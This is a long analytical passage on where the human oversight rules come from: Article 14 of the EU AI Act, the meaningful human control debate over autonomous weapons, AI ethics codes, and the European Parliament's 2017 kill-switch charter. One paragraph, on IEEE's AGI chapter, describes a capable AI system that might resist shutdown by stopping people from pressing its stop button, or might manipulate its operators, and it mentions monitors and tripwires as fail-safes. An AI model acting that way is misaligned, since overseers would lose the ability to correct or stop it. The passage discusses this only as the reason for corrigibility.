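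Most of Article 14 is closer to product safety law than to the GDPR. The article binds the manufacturer, applies before the system goes on sale and covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive had already defined. That directive also required most machines to have an emergency stop, and Article 22 of the GDPR contains nothing similar. Providers of high-risk systems must check that their systems comply with the rules and apply the CE mark, as makers of toys and lifts do. The legislators based the AI Act mainly on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, and used its data protection power only for certain rules on biometrics and risk assessment in law enforcement.

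The GDPR's restriction on automated decisions and Article 14 of the AI Act also differ in purpose. Celeste and De Gregorio argue in *Digital Humanism* that the GDPR restricts automated decisions, even if machines can make them faster and more accurately, to protect dignity, the rule of law and due process, which they think should outrank efficiency. The Council of Europe took the same approach when it updated Convention 108 in 2018, adding a right concerning automated decisions and a reference to human dignity in the preamble. Article 14 refers to fundamental rights, but it treats them, like health and safety, as something that a badly functioning or misused system might put at risk.

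Article 14 therefore owes more to product safety law than to data protection law. The influence of data protection is easier to see in Article 26, which requires a competent overseer with real authority. The exception in Article 14 is the rule that two people must confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule stops an organisation from acting against a particular person based only on a machine's output, although the legislators may simply have wanted to catch false matches.

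## Meaningful human control, from weapons talks to civilian AI

While the EU was still negotiating the GDPR, campaigners against autonomous weapons faced Bygrave's problem of human approval that is only a formality. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on doesn't really control the attack. The campaigners responded by calling for *meaningful human control*, a standard that requires a person's control over an attack to be more than nominal. The phrase has since spread to civilian AI, and the EU's ethics advisers used it in 2018. Its contribution to the human oversight requirement is harder to determine, because data protection and product safety law already contained similar ideas.

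### From Berlin to Geneva

An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after launch. In 2010, experts convened by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control warned in their Berlin Statement of "the loss of human control" over security, lethal force and the conduct of war. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), quotes the statement but points out that both sides of the debate talked about human control. The US Department of Defense used the term in a 2012 directive, and Britain promised in its policy that weapon systems would always operate under human control.

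A government can promise human control without saying what the human will do. In a 2013 commentary on British policy, Article 36, a UK-based NGO named after a treaty article on reviewing new weapons (not an article of EU law), added the word "meaningful". It then brought the phrase to Geneva, where states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as mines. The NGO wrote briefing papers for delegates to the CCW meetings of November 2013 and May 2014. At the May meeting, many states welcomed the concept as a useful basis for discussion, while others thought it needed more work. UNIDIR thought the concept was helpful because diplomats could discuss what they expected of people without first having to predict what machines would be able to do.

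### What Article 36 asked for

In April 2016 Richard Moyes, managing partner of Article 36, set out the elements of meaningful human control in a background paper for another CCW meeting. He started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates they should, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any substantial sense.

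Moyes named four elements of meaningful human control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, so that it responds in expected ways, fails without causing disaster and makes sense to the people who use it. Users need accurate information about the outcome they want, the weapon and the place where it will operate, including what kinds of object the weapon will treat as a target and whether it will destroy only that object or everything around it. A person must also make a timely judgement and choose to activate the weapon, with some possibility of timely intervention afterwards. Finally, the commander must be accountable, and so must the wider organisation that builds and maintains the weapon and supplies the information.

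These elements don't require someone to watch the weapon at every moment. Moyes wrote only that a system operating for a long time "may" need a way for people to stop it. But he thought control weakens as a weapon covers more ground or runs longer, because civilians arrive, vehicles leave and the commander's aims may change. A weapon that searches a stretch of open sea for an hour might therefore be under better control than one that searches a few streets for just as long.

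Moyes makes a legal argument for applying the standard to each attack. International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, places its duties on people, so a machine programmed to strike certain heat patterns isn't applying the law, even if the results match the rules. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the people who plan or decide on an attack must verify the target, choose their means and method, and cancel the attack in certain circumstances. Moyes infers that a machine may not go from one attack to the next unless a person makes a new legal judgement each time and has the means to act on it.

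This argument applies even to a weapon that can tell soldiers from civilians very accurately, because no person would be making the judgement that the law expects of a person. France's 1978 rule for judges similarly did not depend on machines being inaccurate.

Moyes also worried that the meaning of "attack" would broaden. One attack can already include several strikes on several objects. If a weapon could roam a province for a month, an army might treat the whole month as a single attack and assess its legality only once, at the start. The expected harm might look acceptable overall even though some individual strikes were unlawful. Moyes accepted that existing law does not straightforwardly impose a narrow limit, and he wanted states to agree on a principle that would prevent this broadening. His argument is a good reason to have a boundary, but it doesn't establish how large an area or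 how many hours would be too much.

### The dispute over "meaningful"

As early as 2014, UNIDIR noticed that people were dropping "over individual attacks" and that the shorter phrase, "meaningful human control", had several meanings. Some thought it required an operator to monitor the weapon and make every critical decision, including whether to strike. Others thought people could exercise enough control by designing a system that worked reliably and predictably, even if nobody approved each target.

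The strict reading is hard to reconcile with weapons already in service. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, is highly automatic and has drawn little objection. UNIDIR cites the analyst Paul Scharre, who found that large numbers of uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed at the May 2014 meeting. Either those standards were too demanding or people tolerate less control than they say they want, at least when a weapon sits in one place and destroys rockets. Keeping human intervention possible is also difficult, because armed forces may want autonomy most when an enemy has jammed their communications and nobody can reach the weapon to stop it.

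A third reading treats control as a set of processes and rules. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Heather Roff and Moyes, divided it into what happens before, during and after the fighting. Designers, buyers and trainers exercise some control before a war starts, commanders exercise it over attacks, and courts or military authorities hold people to account later. Roff and Moyes still demanded control during attacks, so they did not regard good procedures as a replacement for it. But they interpreted "timely" intervention loosely. It could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system could intervene if events moved too fast for a person. An automatic cut-out might then count towards human control, although the phrase suggests control by a person.

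Critics complained that "meaningful" was vague. Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" would be just as vague until states said what kind of control they required, and that the word was there to show they still had to do so. UNIDIR added that humanitarian law already uses undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering". These are fair defences of a phrase meant to start a negotiation, but they don't help an engineer who has to build a weapon or a car that meets the standard.

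### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to fill that gap in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They drew on the debate about free will, where John Fischer and Mark Ravizza had asked what kind of control makes people responsible for their everyday actions. Fischer and Ravizza answered that the process behind the action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see every reason to go out and help a stranger in the street and still be unable to do it, so the process fails to respond to reasons. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and they turn the two requirements into necessary conditions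 for the system.

The first condition is *tracking*. A system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware separate a person from the effects. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a person knows something only if her belief would have changed had the facts been different. Suppose a tennis fan mistakes a recording of last year's final for the live match, sees Federer win and concludes that he is this year's champion. He did win this year too, but the fan doesn't know it, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

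A weapon that checks for children near a target has to meet a similar test. It would detect children if they were there and report none if they were not. A correct answer on one occasion isn't enough. The philosophers give the example of an image classifier that seemed very good at telling photographs of wolves from those of huskies. Most of the wolves had snow behind them, and the program was detecting the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

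Tracking also requires the system to act on the facts. If the children's presence gives the commander a reason to call off the strike, the system has to behave accordingly. The philosophers don't demand perfect reliability, and they accept that someone must set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. The reasons can belong to designers, legislators or policymakers rather than the operator.

The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for what it does. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is still to blame, because the crash traces back to the decision to drink. Similarly, a pilot has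 a duty to check beforehand whether the aircraft's automatic systems will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency, and the designers must not make that check unduly difficult.

### A weapon and a car

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the conditions to weapons and concluded that the robots of 2018 would not meet them if allowed to start attacks unsupervised on a real battlefield. The robots could not reliably distinguish civilians from civilians who appeared to have joined an armed resistance, so they could not track the reasons that humanitarian law makes relevant.

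But the two philosophers do not insist that a person decide on each attack, and they accept that control can operate at a distance in space and time. They agree in part with the legal scholar Mark Roorda, who argued that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launching an autonomous weapon. They reject the assumption that existing procedures ensure the commander understands the weapon, because an official duty to assess it doesn't make anyone capable of doing so. The commander would have to consider, among other things, its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, its resistance to hacking and whether anyone could switch it off at once.

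Tracing can therefore fail without any misuse. Suppose the programmers know exactly what a weapon can't do but assume that the army is responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do because they lack training. Nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, as tracing requires. On this account, the weapon is outside meaningful human control, even if a commander approved the launch and could have stopped it.

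In the opposite case, a commander seeking an advantage knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war, and it does what she wanted. The philosophers count this as meaningful human control, because the weapon tracked her reasons and its actions trace back to her. That fits ordinary usage, since a murderer controls the gun, and it makes the commander easy to blame. But the same weapon would not be under meaningful human control if the relevant reasons were the legislators' instead of hers. The philosophers admit that people who disagree about values may also disagree about whether a system satisfies the tracking condition, which limits the condition's use as a test for regulators.

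The tracking condition works better for an automated car, because there is more agreement about which reasons the car should respond to. It should follow all official traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions among road users, but not necessarily its driver's personal interpretation of them. A car that won't speed when its owner is late is still under meaningful human control, though by society rather than the owner. Engineers can also help meet the condition by changing the road. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still satisfy it if the car has a separate lane where it never meets them.

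In the fatal 2016 crash that the philosophers mention, a car in autonomous mode mistook a large white truck for sky. The car plainly failed to track a fact that mattered to everyone involved. Whether tracing also failed depends on what the driver and the manufacturer understood about such errors, and on whether either felt responsible for preventing them. The philosophers want designers to find out whether drivers are able and motivated in practice to do their remaining tasks, and to provide new training and licences if they are not.

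Their version of the standard is therefore less strict than Article 36's about when a person must act, but stricter about what someone must understand. It fits civilian technology more easily, since nobody expects a driver to authorise each turn of the wheel.

### How the idea reached EU policy

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote in their account, published on 28 February 2018, that political discussions had so far applied meaningful human control almost exclusively to weapons. Nine days later, the concept appeared in an EU document on AI in general, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018). The group is an independent body that advises the European Commission, and van den Hoven was the statement's rapporteur.

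This link is well documented. The statement says that meaningful human control was "first suggested" for weapons and cites a 2015 paper by Article 36. It explains the principle in almost the same words as the philosophers' article, including the phrase "computers and their algorithms". It also mentions self-driving cars alongside weapons and says that the software in the two is not very different. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) likewise says that the term was invented in the weapons debate and that people now use it in many other contexts.

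The group probably overstated support for the principle when it wrote that a majority of the CCW's member states had endorsed a prohibition on weapons that require no meaningful human control. Van den Hoven's own article quotes a Human Rights Watch overview according to which not all states had embraced the concept, and only nine had called for a pre-emptive ban by November 2015. Many states had agreed that people should keep some control over weapons, but that is a much weaker commitment than endorsing a prohibition.

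The phrase appears in the statement's reasoning but not in the nine principles at the end. The principle of autonomy comes closest. It calls for people to be able to choose whether, when and how to delegate decisions to machines, and for systems to be transparent and predictable enough that users can intervene or "terminate" them. Transparency, predictability and the ability to intervene are also on Article 36's 2016 list, though the group does not cite the list there. A separate passage bases "meaningful human intervention and participation" on human dignity and opposes managing people as we manage objects or data. This seems much closer to the European Commission's old worry about a person's "data shadow" than to anything in the law of war.

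In a March 2018 announcement republished by Wired-Gov, the Commission gave a new expert group the task of drafting ethics guidelines for AI and said the drafting would build on the advisers' recent statement. Documents therefore link Article 36 to the advisers' statement, and the statement to the plan for what became the 2019 guidelines on "human agency and oversight". They show that the Commission wanted the drafters to use the statement, but not that the drafters took this idea from it.

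The other similarities are not evidence that civilian AI rules borrowed from the weapons talks. The EU's data protection authorities also used the word "meaningful" in their February 2018 guidelines, but their concern was evasion of the GDPR. Article 14 of the AI Act resembles tracing in requiring overseers to understand the system, but it has no equivalent of tracing's other requirement, that a person recognises they may be held responsible. The stop button in Article 14 resembles the intervention that the campaign group Article 36 wanted for some weapons, but it more likely came from machinery law.

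Ideas also travelled from civilian technology to weapons. Roff and Moyes took "responsible innovation" from the academic study of science and technology, and they described the elements of control for technology in general before applying them to force. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, funded their work and also launched the Asilomar AI Principles, a civilian ethics code. Some exchange was likely because the same people and funders were active in both debates, but a shared funder doesn't prove that one text influenced another.

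The AI Act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, though it does cover a system sold to both armies and police forces. Article 14 therefore does not require human oversight of autonomous weapons. For that, EU member states depend on humanitarian law, their own policies and the outcome of the weapons talks in Geneva.

### The UN talks in late 2026

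In 2023 the CCW's member states told a group of government experts to formulate, by consensus, the elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The Netherlands chaired the group and developed a draft known as the rolling text. At the group's September 2025 session, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states supported it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

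The group's final session, in September 2026, weakened the text. The Washington Post reported, citing documents and three anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats had forced out several safeguards at the end. One would have required people to review targets selected by AI (IANS, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, 2026). Another would have required the weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner (Yu, *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, 2026), the two adjectives that had headed Article 36's list ten years earlier. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), written for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that the changes came in a closed meeting to which each of the two countries had brought about ten lawyers, and that smaller delegations could hardly keep up.

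Supporters of a treaty still thought they could use the adopted report. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but gave states a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

The decision was left to a review conference in Geneva in November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on binding rules, and most states at first backed a plan to finish a protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a report for the newsletter of an advocacy group that favours a treaty, describes how the text was cut back during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both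 expressions, and by half past three the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

On 21 November the conference agreed to develop a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a legally binding agreement in 2026. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can still block the result.

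## Human control in the ethics codes of 2016 to 2018

Engineers, companies and campaigners were writing ethics codes for AI in general while diplomats argued about control over weapons. The European Parliament annexed a charter for robotics engineers to its 2017 resolution. Most of these codes mention human control, but they differ on what people should control. Some cover the decision to hand a task to a machine, others cover the machine while it runs, and a few cover the research that produces it.

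### The British robotics rules of 2010

In September 2010 two British research councils, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), held a meeting of people from technology, industry, law and the arts. The group wrote five rules for robotics, which Boden, Bryson and colleagues later republished with a commentary in *Principles of robotics* (2017). The rules were for the people who design, sell and use robots, because the group saw robots as tools. It thought the novelist Isaac Asimov had this the wrong way round when he invented laws for robots to obey.

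The second rule is that "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." If a robot breaks the law, at least one person must answer for it. Under the fifth rule, anyone should be able to find out who is responsible for a robot. The group suggested a register like Britain's for car keepers, so that an injured person would know whom to contact first.

None of the five rules requires a person to be able to supervise a robot or stop it. The commentary mentions off-switches only once, after an example of a care robot that records a vulnerable person around the clock. It presents them as one way for designers to respect privacy and similar rights. Under these rules, a person can therefore be fully responsible for a robot they cannot control. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, raised the related problem that if only people can be responsible, using a robot replaces a responsible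 agent with a machine that cannot be responsible. She thought the implications needed analysis.

### The Asilomar principles

The best-known code of the period, the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), came from a conference that the Future of Life Institute held at Asilomar, California, on 5–8 January 2017. The code has 23 principles. Number 16, "Human Control", says that humans "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and that the purpose of delegating is "to accomplish human-chosen objectives".

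This principle covers only the choice to delegate. If a hospital's managers decide to let software allocate beds without any check by staff, they comply because they chose whether and how to delegate, even if nobody can override the result. The principle also doesn't specify which humans should choose, and in this example the patients had no say. Principle 8, on courts, is similarly permissive. An AI system involved in a judicial decision need only give an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. French law, by contrast, had been at its strictest on automation in court decisions since 1978.

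The psychologist Joshua Greene found it hard to say what would violate principle 16. He told Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, that people build every AI system and so have in some sense delegated every decision it makes. He still liked the spirit of the principle, which he took to mean that people should consciously decide which decisions to hand over. That is manageable for a walking robot, whose operator can let the machine decide where to place each foot. But Greene asked how anyone could delegate anything "without delegating everything" to a flexible system that is just told to solve a problem, since nobody spells out everything the system mustn't do along the way.

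Two other principles, both under the heading "Longer-term Issues", deal with much more dangerous systems. Principle 21 requires that risks from AI, especially catastrophic or existential ones, be "subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact", but it doesn't mention control. Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. The Asilomar principles therefore address what lawmakers now call loss of control mostly outside principle 16, "Human Control". A developer could satisfy principle 16 by choosing to build a self-improving system and still break principle 22.

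The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) reports that the institute's staff wrote the first list of principles by collecting opinions from existing reports and looking for overlaps. They surveyed the participants before the conference and revised the list heavily. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles, sometimes producing several competing versions of one principle, and a final survey measured support for each version. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported.

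This is a more careful measure of agreement than most codes offer, but the participants were a little over 100 invited people. The threshold also favoured wording that few people could object to, which may explain why principle 16 is so hard to violate. Even supporters had reservations. The computer scientist Dan Weld, for example, agreed with the principle against assuming upper limits on AI's capabilities, but was bothered that it seemed to imply superhuman AI was an immediate danger.

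The list later received 5,720 signatures. *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, an encyclopedia article, counts 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others among the signatories, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Signatories endorsed the whole list, so the total is weak evidence of support for any one principle.

### IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*

IEEE is a professional association of engineers that also writes technical standards, including the one behind Wi-Fi. On 13 December 2016, its new ethics initiative published the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) for comment. More than a hundred experts worked on it in committees. Each committee wrote its own chapter, so the draft contains several views of human control.

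The committee on general principles proposed four principles, on human benefit, responsibility, transparency and education, but none on control. Winfield (2016) recounts in *Ethically Aligned Design*, a blog post named after the draft, that one of the drafters of the British rules co-chaired this committee. The committee also wanted a register of systems, but it would record technical matters such as a system's intended use, training data and algorithms.

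The committee on weapons endorsed meaningful human control, but the law committee was more sceptical of human oversight. It wrote that oversight "should only be required" when an AI system mainly serves to improve human performance or eliminate human error. For a system that mainly provides convenience, such as a self-driving car, it thought that oversight would defeat the purpose. This is an odd place to draw the line, because a self-driving car can kill someone. But the committee said that, given the abilities of AI at the time, AI systems should under no circumstances make court decisions. It also wanted people to be able to appeal to a human when government software decided their case.

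The law committee argued that states should not automatically hold the person who switches on an AI system liable for what it does. If anyone involved in operating the system is liable, the committee wrote, it is most likely the person who oversees or manages it while it runs. The committee therefore said companies should have written policies on who is qualified to use a system, what training operators need and what they can expect from the system. Holding overseers liable is fair when they can prevent the harm, but much less fair when they have only a few seconds to notice a fault in a system that almost never fails. John Havens, the initiative's executive director, told Conn that the most dangerous situation was one in which people hear that a system works 99 per cent of the time and that they should just sit there.

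Another chapter covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems with very broad abilities. It recommended that such systems be *corrigible*, meaning that operators can shut them down and modify them, and the systems at least do not resist. A stop button alone would not be enough, because a capable system might try to keep people from pressing it. The committee wanted designers to treat monitors, tripwires and closed test environments as fail-safes instead of the first line of defence. It did not consider a system "safe by design" if the system had strong incentives to manipulate its operators, even if restrictions prevented the manipulation.

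The same chapter recommended that organisations set up review boards for projects to build very capable systems. The boards would decide in advance which events called for a special review, such as a system dramatically exceeding expectations, improving itself rapidly or failing to be corrigible. The recommendation places controls on developers and is much more specific than Asilomar's "strict safety and control measures".

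IEEE received more than two hundred pages of comments and released a second version in December 2017. Its *Executive Summary* asks governments and industry to identify decisions that people should never delegate to such systems, and to ensure "effective human control" over them. This goes further than the Asilomar principles, which let people delegate whatever they choose, but the summary does not list those decisions itself. The second version's five general principles now included accountability for both designers and operators. IEEE also gave the section on advanced systems a more doubtful heading, which referred to "alleged" AGI, but the section still warned that, according to some theories, unintended behaviour would become harder to correct as systems improved.

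The first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2019, states that its views are not necessarily those of its authors' institutions. Of its eight general principles, the one on human rights includes the statement that AI systems should always be "subordinate to human judgment and control". Under the principle on competence, creators should specify the knowledge and skill needed for safe operation, and operators should adhere to those requirements. The edition has no separate chapter on AGI, so the most detailed proposals for controlling advanced systems dropped out of the final text.

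The initiative also inspired a series of technical standards projects, and by the second version there were eleven, numbered P7000 to P7010, on subjects such as transparency, bias and data privacy. IEEE published P7000, a process for addressing ethical concerns during design, as a standard in 2021. P7009, on fail-safe design, comes closest to the kill switch. None of the eleven is specifically about human oversight, and companies adopt IEEE standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them.

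### Google and Montreal

Google published AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a military drone project. In one of them, it promised that its AI technologies would be "subject to appropriate human direction and control". Google would judge what was appropriate, and outsiders had no way to enforce the promise. The company replaced the principles in February 2025 and now uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", so legal vocabulary may have been influencing the codes by then.

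The Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, which the Université de Montréal launched in December 2018 after public consultations, is much more definite. When a decision affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation, a human being should make the final decision "where time and circumstance permit". For a decision to kill, the declaration allows no exception. A bank that automatically refused a loan could probably comply with Google's principle by offering an appeal. Under the Montreal text, an employee would have to make the initial decision, which is close to what the European Parliament had failed to get into the GDPR.

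### How often the codes mention control

In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, then at ETH Zurich, published *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*. They searched the web and existing collections, using a protocol adapted from systematic reviews, and found 84 documents. They then coded the texts by hand and grouped the results into eleven principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents. The principle of freedom and autonomy appeared in 34, or 40 per cent.

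That category is an imperfect measure of human control. It includes consent, choice and empowerment, so a code could count if it called only for consent to data use. The category might also exclude a code that called for a stop button purely for safety.

In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 documents, chosen for their prominence and variety rather than to cover every code. They sorted 47 principles into eight themes, and 69 per cent of the documents included at least one principle under "human control of technology". Only a third called for human review of automated decisions, and 8 per cent for a right to opt out of them. The most common demand, in 42 per cent, was for human control of some other or unspecified kind.

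The figures of 40 and 69 per cent don't conflict, because the two teams counted different things in different samples. But neither figure shows that many groups reached the same view independently. The IEEE draft says that AI systems must be "verifiably safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime". Principle 6 of the Asilomar list, which dates from about three weeks later, is nearly identical. The two texts also share a phrase about dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity, so some of the apparent consensus is copying. The consensus is also regional, because most codes came from wealthy countries, and IEEE acknowledged that its first draft was mainly the work of people from North America and Europe.

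### Too vague to bind anyone?

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued against relying on such codes. Medicine also has broad ethical principles, but it has other supports that AI development largely lacked. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, and they have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and courts and licensing bodies that hold them to account. In his view, agreement on a phrase like "human control" can hide disagreement about what it requires.

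Some experimental evidence suggests that ethics codes have little effect by themselves. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers eleven ethical scenarios from software work. Some participants first saw the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, and their answers did not differ noticeably from those of the rest. The study tested a single brief exposure to a general professional code, so it is weaker evidence about codes that companies build into their procedures.

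Defenders of the codes can reply that the codes were never meant to bind anyone. The British group said its rules were "not intended as hard-and-fast laws" but as a contribution to debate. On this view, the codes succeeded if they gave legislators words and ideas to use later. They did influence some later documents. A 2016 British standard on robot ethics incorporated the 2010 rules, and Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, notes that the standard lists deception as a hazard, a concern of the fourth rule. A 2023 California resolution, in the version on LegiScan, reproduces the Asilomar principles word for word. But both documents are soft law, so neither made a code binding.

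The AI Act is a better test of the reply, which holds up only in part. IEEE's 2016 draft uses the phrase "human oversight" in a recommendation to require it less often. Article 14 of the Act requires it for every high-risk system, including some that the law committee would probably have exempted as conveniences. The article does not use Asilomar's word "delegate". Its nearest provision lets an overseer decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system. This replaces a general choice about delegation with a power that someone can use in a specific case, which is much easier to check.

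IEEE's demand for trained and qualified operators is closer to what Article 26 requires of deployers. But the drafters need not have taken the idea from IEEE, because factories had long trained the people who run dangerous machines, and the 2018 GDPR guidelines had already called for competent reviewers. The Act has no general equivalent of the Montreal rule that a person should make the final decision.

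The AI Act's wording comes closest to these codes in recital 110, on the most capable general-purpose models. Like Asilomar's principle 22, the recital mentions "self-replicating" AI, along with models that train other models. This similarity doesn't show that the Act drew on Asilomar, because the recital attributes its list of risks only to unnamed "international approaches", and AI researchers were familiar with the idea long before 2017. Human oversight itself has a better-documented route into the Act, through the EU's own 2019 ethics guidelines.

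## The European Parliament's 2017 call for kill switches

The European Parliament's robotics charter was an ethics code attached to a request for legislation. In January 2017, news outlets reported on one line of it, an instruction to robot designers to build in kill switches.

Parliament's legal affairs committee had set up a working group on robotics and AI two years earlier. The rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and steers it through Parliament, was Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg. Her *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (Delvaux, 2016), dated 31 May, proposed asking the Commission for a directive on robots. The draft was mostly about who should pay when a robot causes damage. The committee approved an amended version in January 2017, and the full Parliament debated it on 15 February and adopted it the next day.

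The vote was probably 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. These figures appear in Parliament's press release, reprinted in EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU wide liability rules* (2017), and in Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017). *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary on Parliament's Legislative Observatory, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation, lists more than two dozen roll-call votes on the report, so the summary's figures may come from the wrong one.

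### What the committee cut and what it added

Recital I of the draft warned that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". It added that, without preparation, this could challenge humanity's capacity "to control its own creation" and perhaps "to ensure the survival of the species". The adopted resolution, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), retains very little of this. Its recital P says only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term".

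The committee made this cut before the plenary vote. The short version already appears in the text it sent to the full Parliament, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017). The committee also added warnings against stifling innovation, so it seems to have wanted a calmer text in general. Some members still found it too fearful. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, said in the plenary debate that it was wrong to mix science fiction with a real need to address issues like liability.

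The committee had received different advice from the study it commissioned, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, by the French law lecturer Nathalie Nevejans (2016). She wrote that the draft's point about keeping control was "worth reiterating", and suggested identifying the fields of research that could endanger humanity and regulating them, perhaps through a new EU agency. Her example was robots that copy themselves, especially microscopic ones. The resolution contains nothing so specific about what people may build. The closest it comes is an instruction in its annex for designers to get a research ethics committee's approval before testing a robot in a real environment.

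The committee also added two statements about control to the draft. Paragraph 3 calls it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". Recital Q says that "the possibility of human control and verification" must be part of automated and algorithmic decision-making. The committee therefore shifted the concern about control from the future of the species to the people who use machines or are subject to their decisions.

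Recital Q resembles the GDPR, which the EU had adopted nine months earlier, but is weaker. It calls only for human control to be possible, so a bank that refuses loans automatically could satisfy it by letting an employee check the results.

Paragraph 3 is much more demanding, as it calls for human control at all times. This is hard to take literally, because the same resolution defines a robot's autonomy as the ability to take and carry out decisions "independently of external control or influence". If control means that somebody directs the machine, an autonomous robot cannot always be under control. The two passages are consistent only if control means that a person could step in at any time. The members said so explicitly where they wanted more than that. For example, even when a robot assists, a human surgeon must always do the initial planning of a treatment and take the final decision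 on carrying it out.

Parliament also changed the draft's approach to responsibility, under which other parties would bear less responsibility for a robot the more autonomous it was. The resolution instead says that greater autonomy and longer training should increase the responsibility of whoever trained the robot, and that, at least for now, responsibility must lie with a human. This change may have mattered more for human control than the broad wording of paragraph 3, because people who have to pay for the damage a robot causes have a reason to keep control of it.

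### The line in the designers' licence

The kill switch appears in the Charter on Robotics, which Parliament annexed to the resolution. The charter contains codes for engineers and research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. Under the designers' licence, designers "should integrate obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", which "should be consistent with reasonable design objectives". Parliament adopted this line word for word from Delvaux's draft.

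"Opt-out" normally means declining to take part in something, whereas a kill switch turns the machine off. The licence doesn't specify who may use the switch, whether it must cut only the motors or the software too, or what state the robot should be in afterwards. "Obvious" suggests that someone standing nearby should be able to find the switch, but designers could use the words about reasonable design objectives as an excuse to hide it or leave it out. A company that makes security robots, for example, could reasonably argue that an obvious switch would let a burglar disable them.

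The line is also about robots rather than AI in general. The resolution's description of a smart robot includes "at least a minor physical support", so a program that scores loan applicants would not qualify. The line added little for factory robots, because the EU's Machinery Directive already required an emergency stop on most machines.

The licence had no legal force of its own. A resolution is soft law, and in this one Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive. The annex says only that the Commission "should take into account" the charter's principles when it proposes legal acts on robotics. The charter describes its code of conduct as voluntary, and its designers' licence isn't a permit that an authority could issue or withdraw. Nevejans pointed out that a licence is usually a contract, like those people accept when installing software. She concluded that the designers'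 licence had "merely a moral force" unless someone wrote it into a contract, for example between a robot's designer and a customer. She also thought that combining codes and licences of differing force in one charter would make it hard to interpret.

### The headlines and the electronic person

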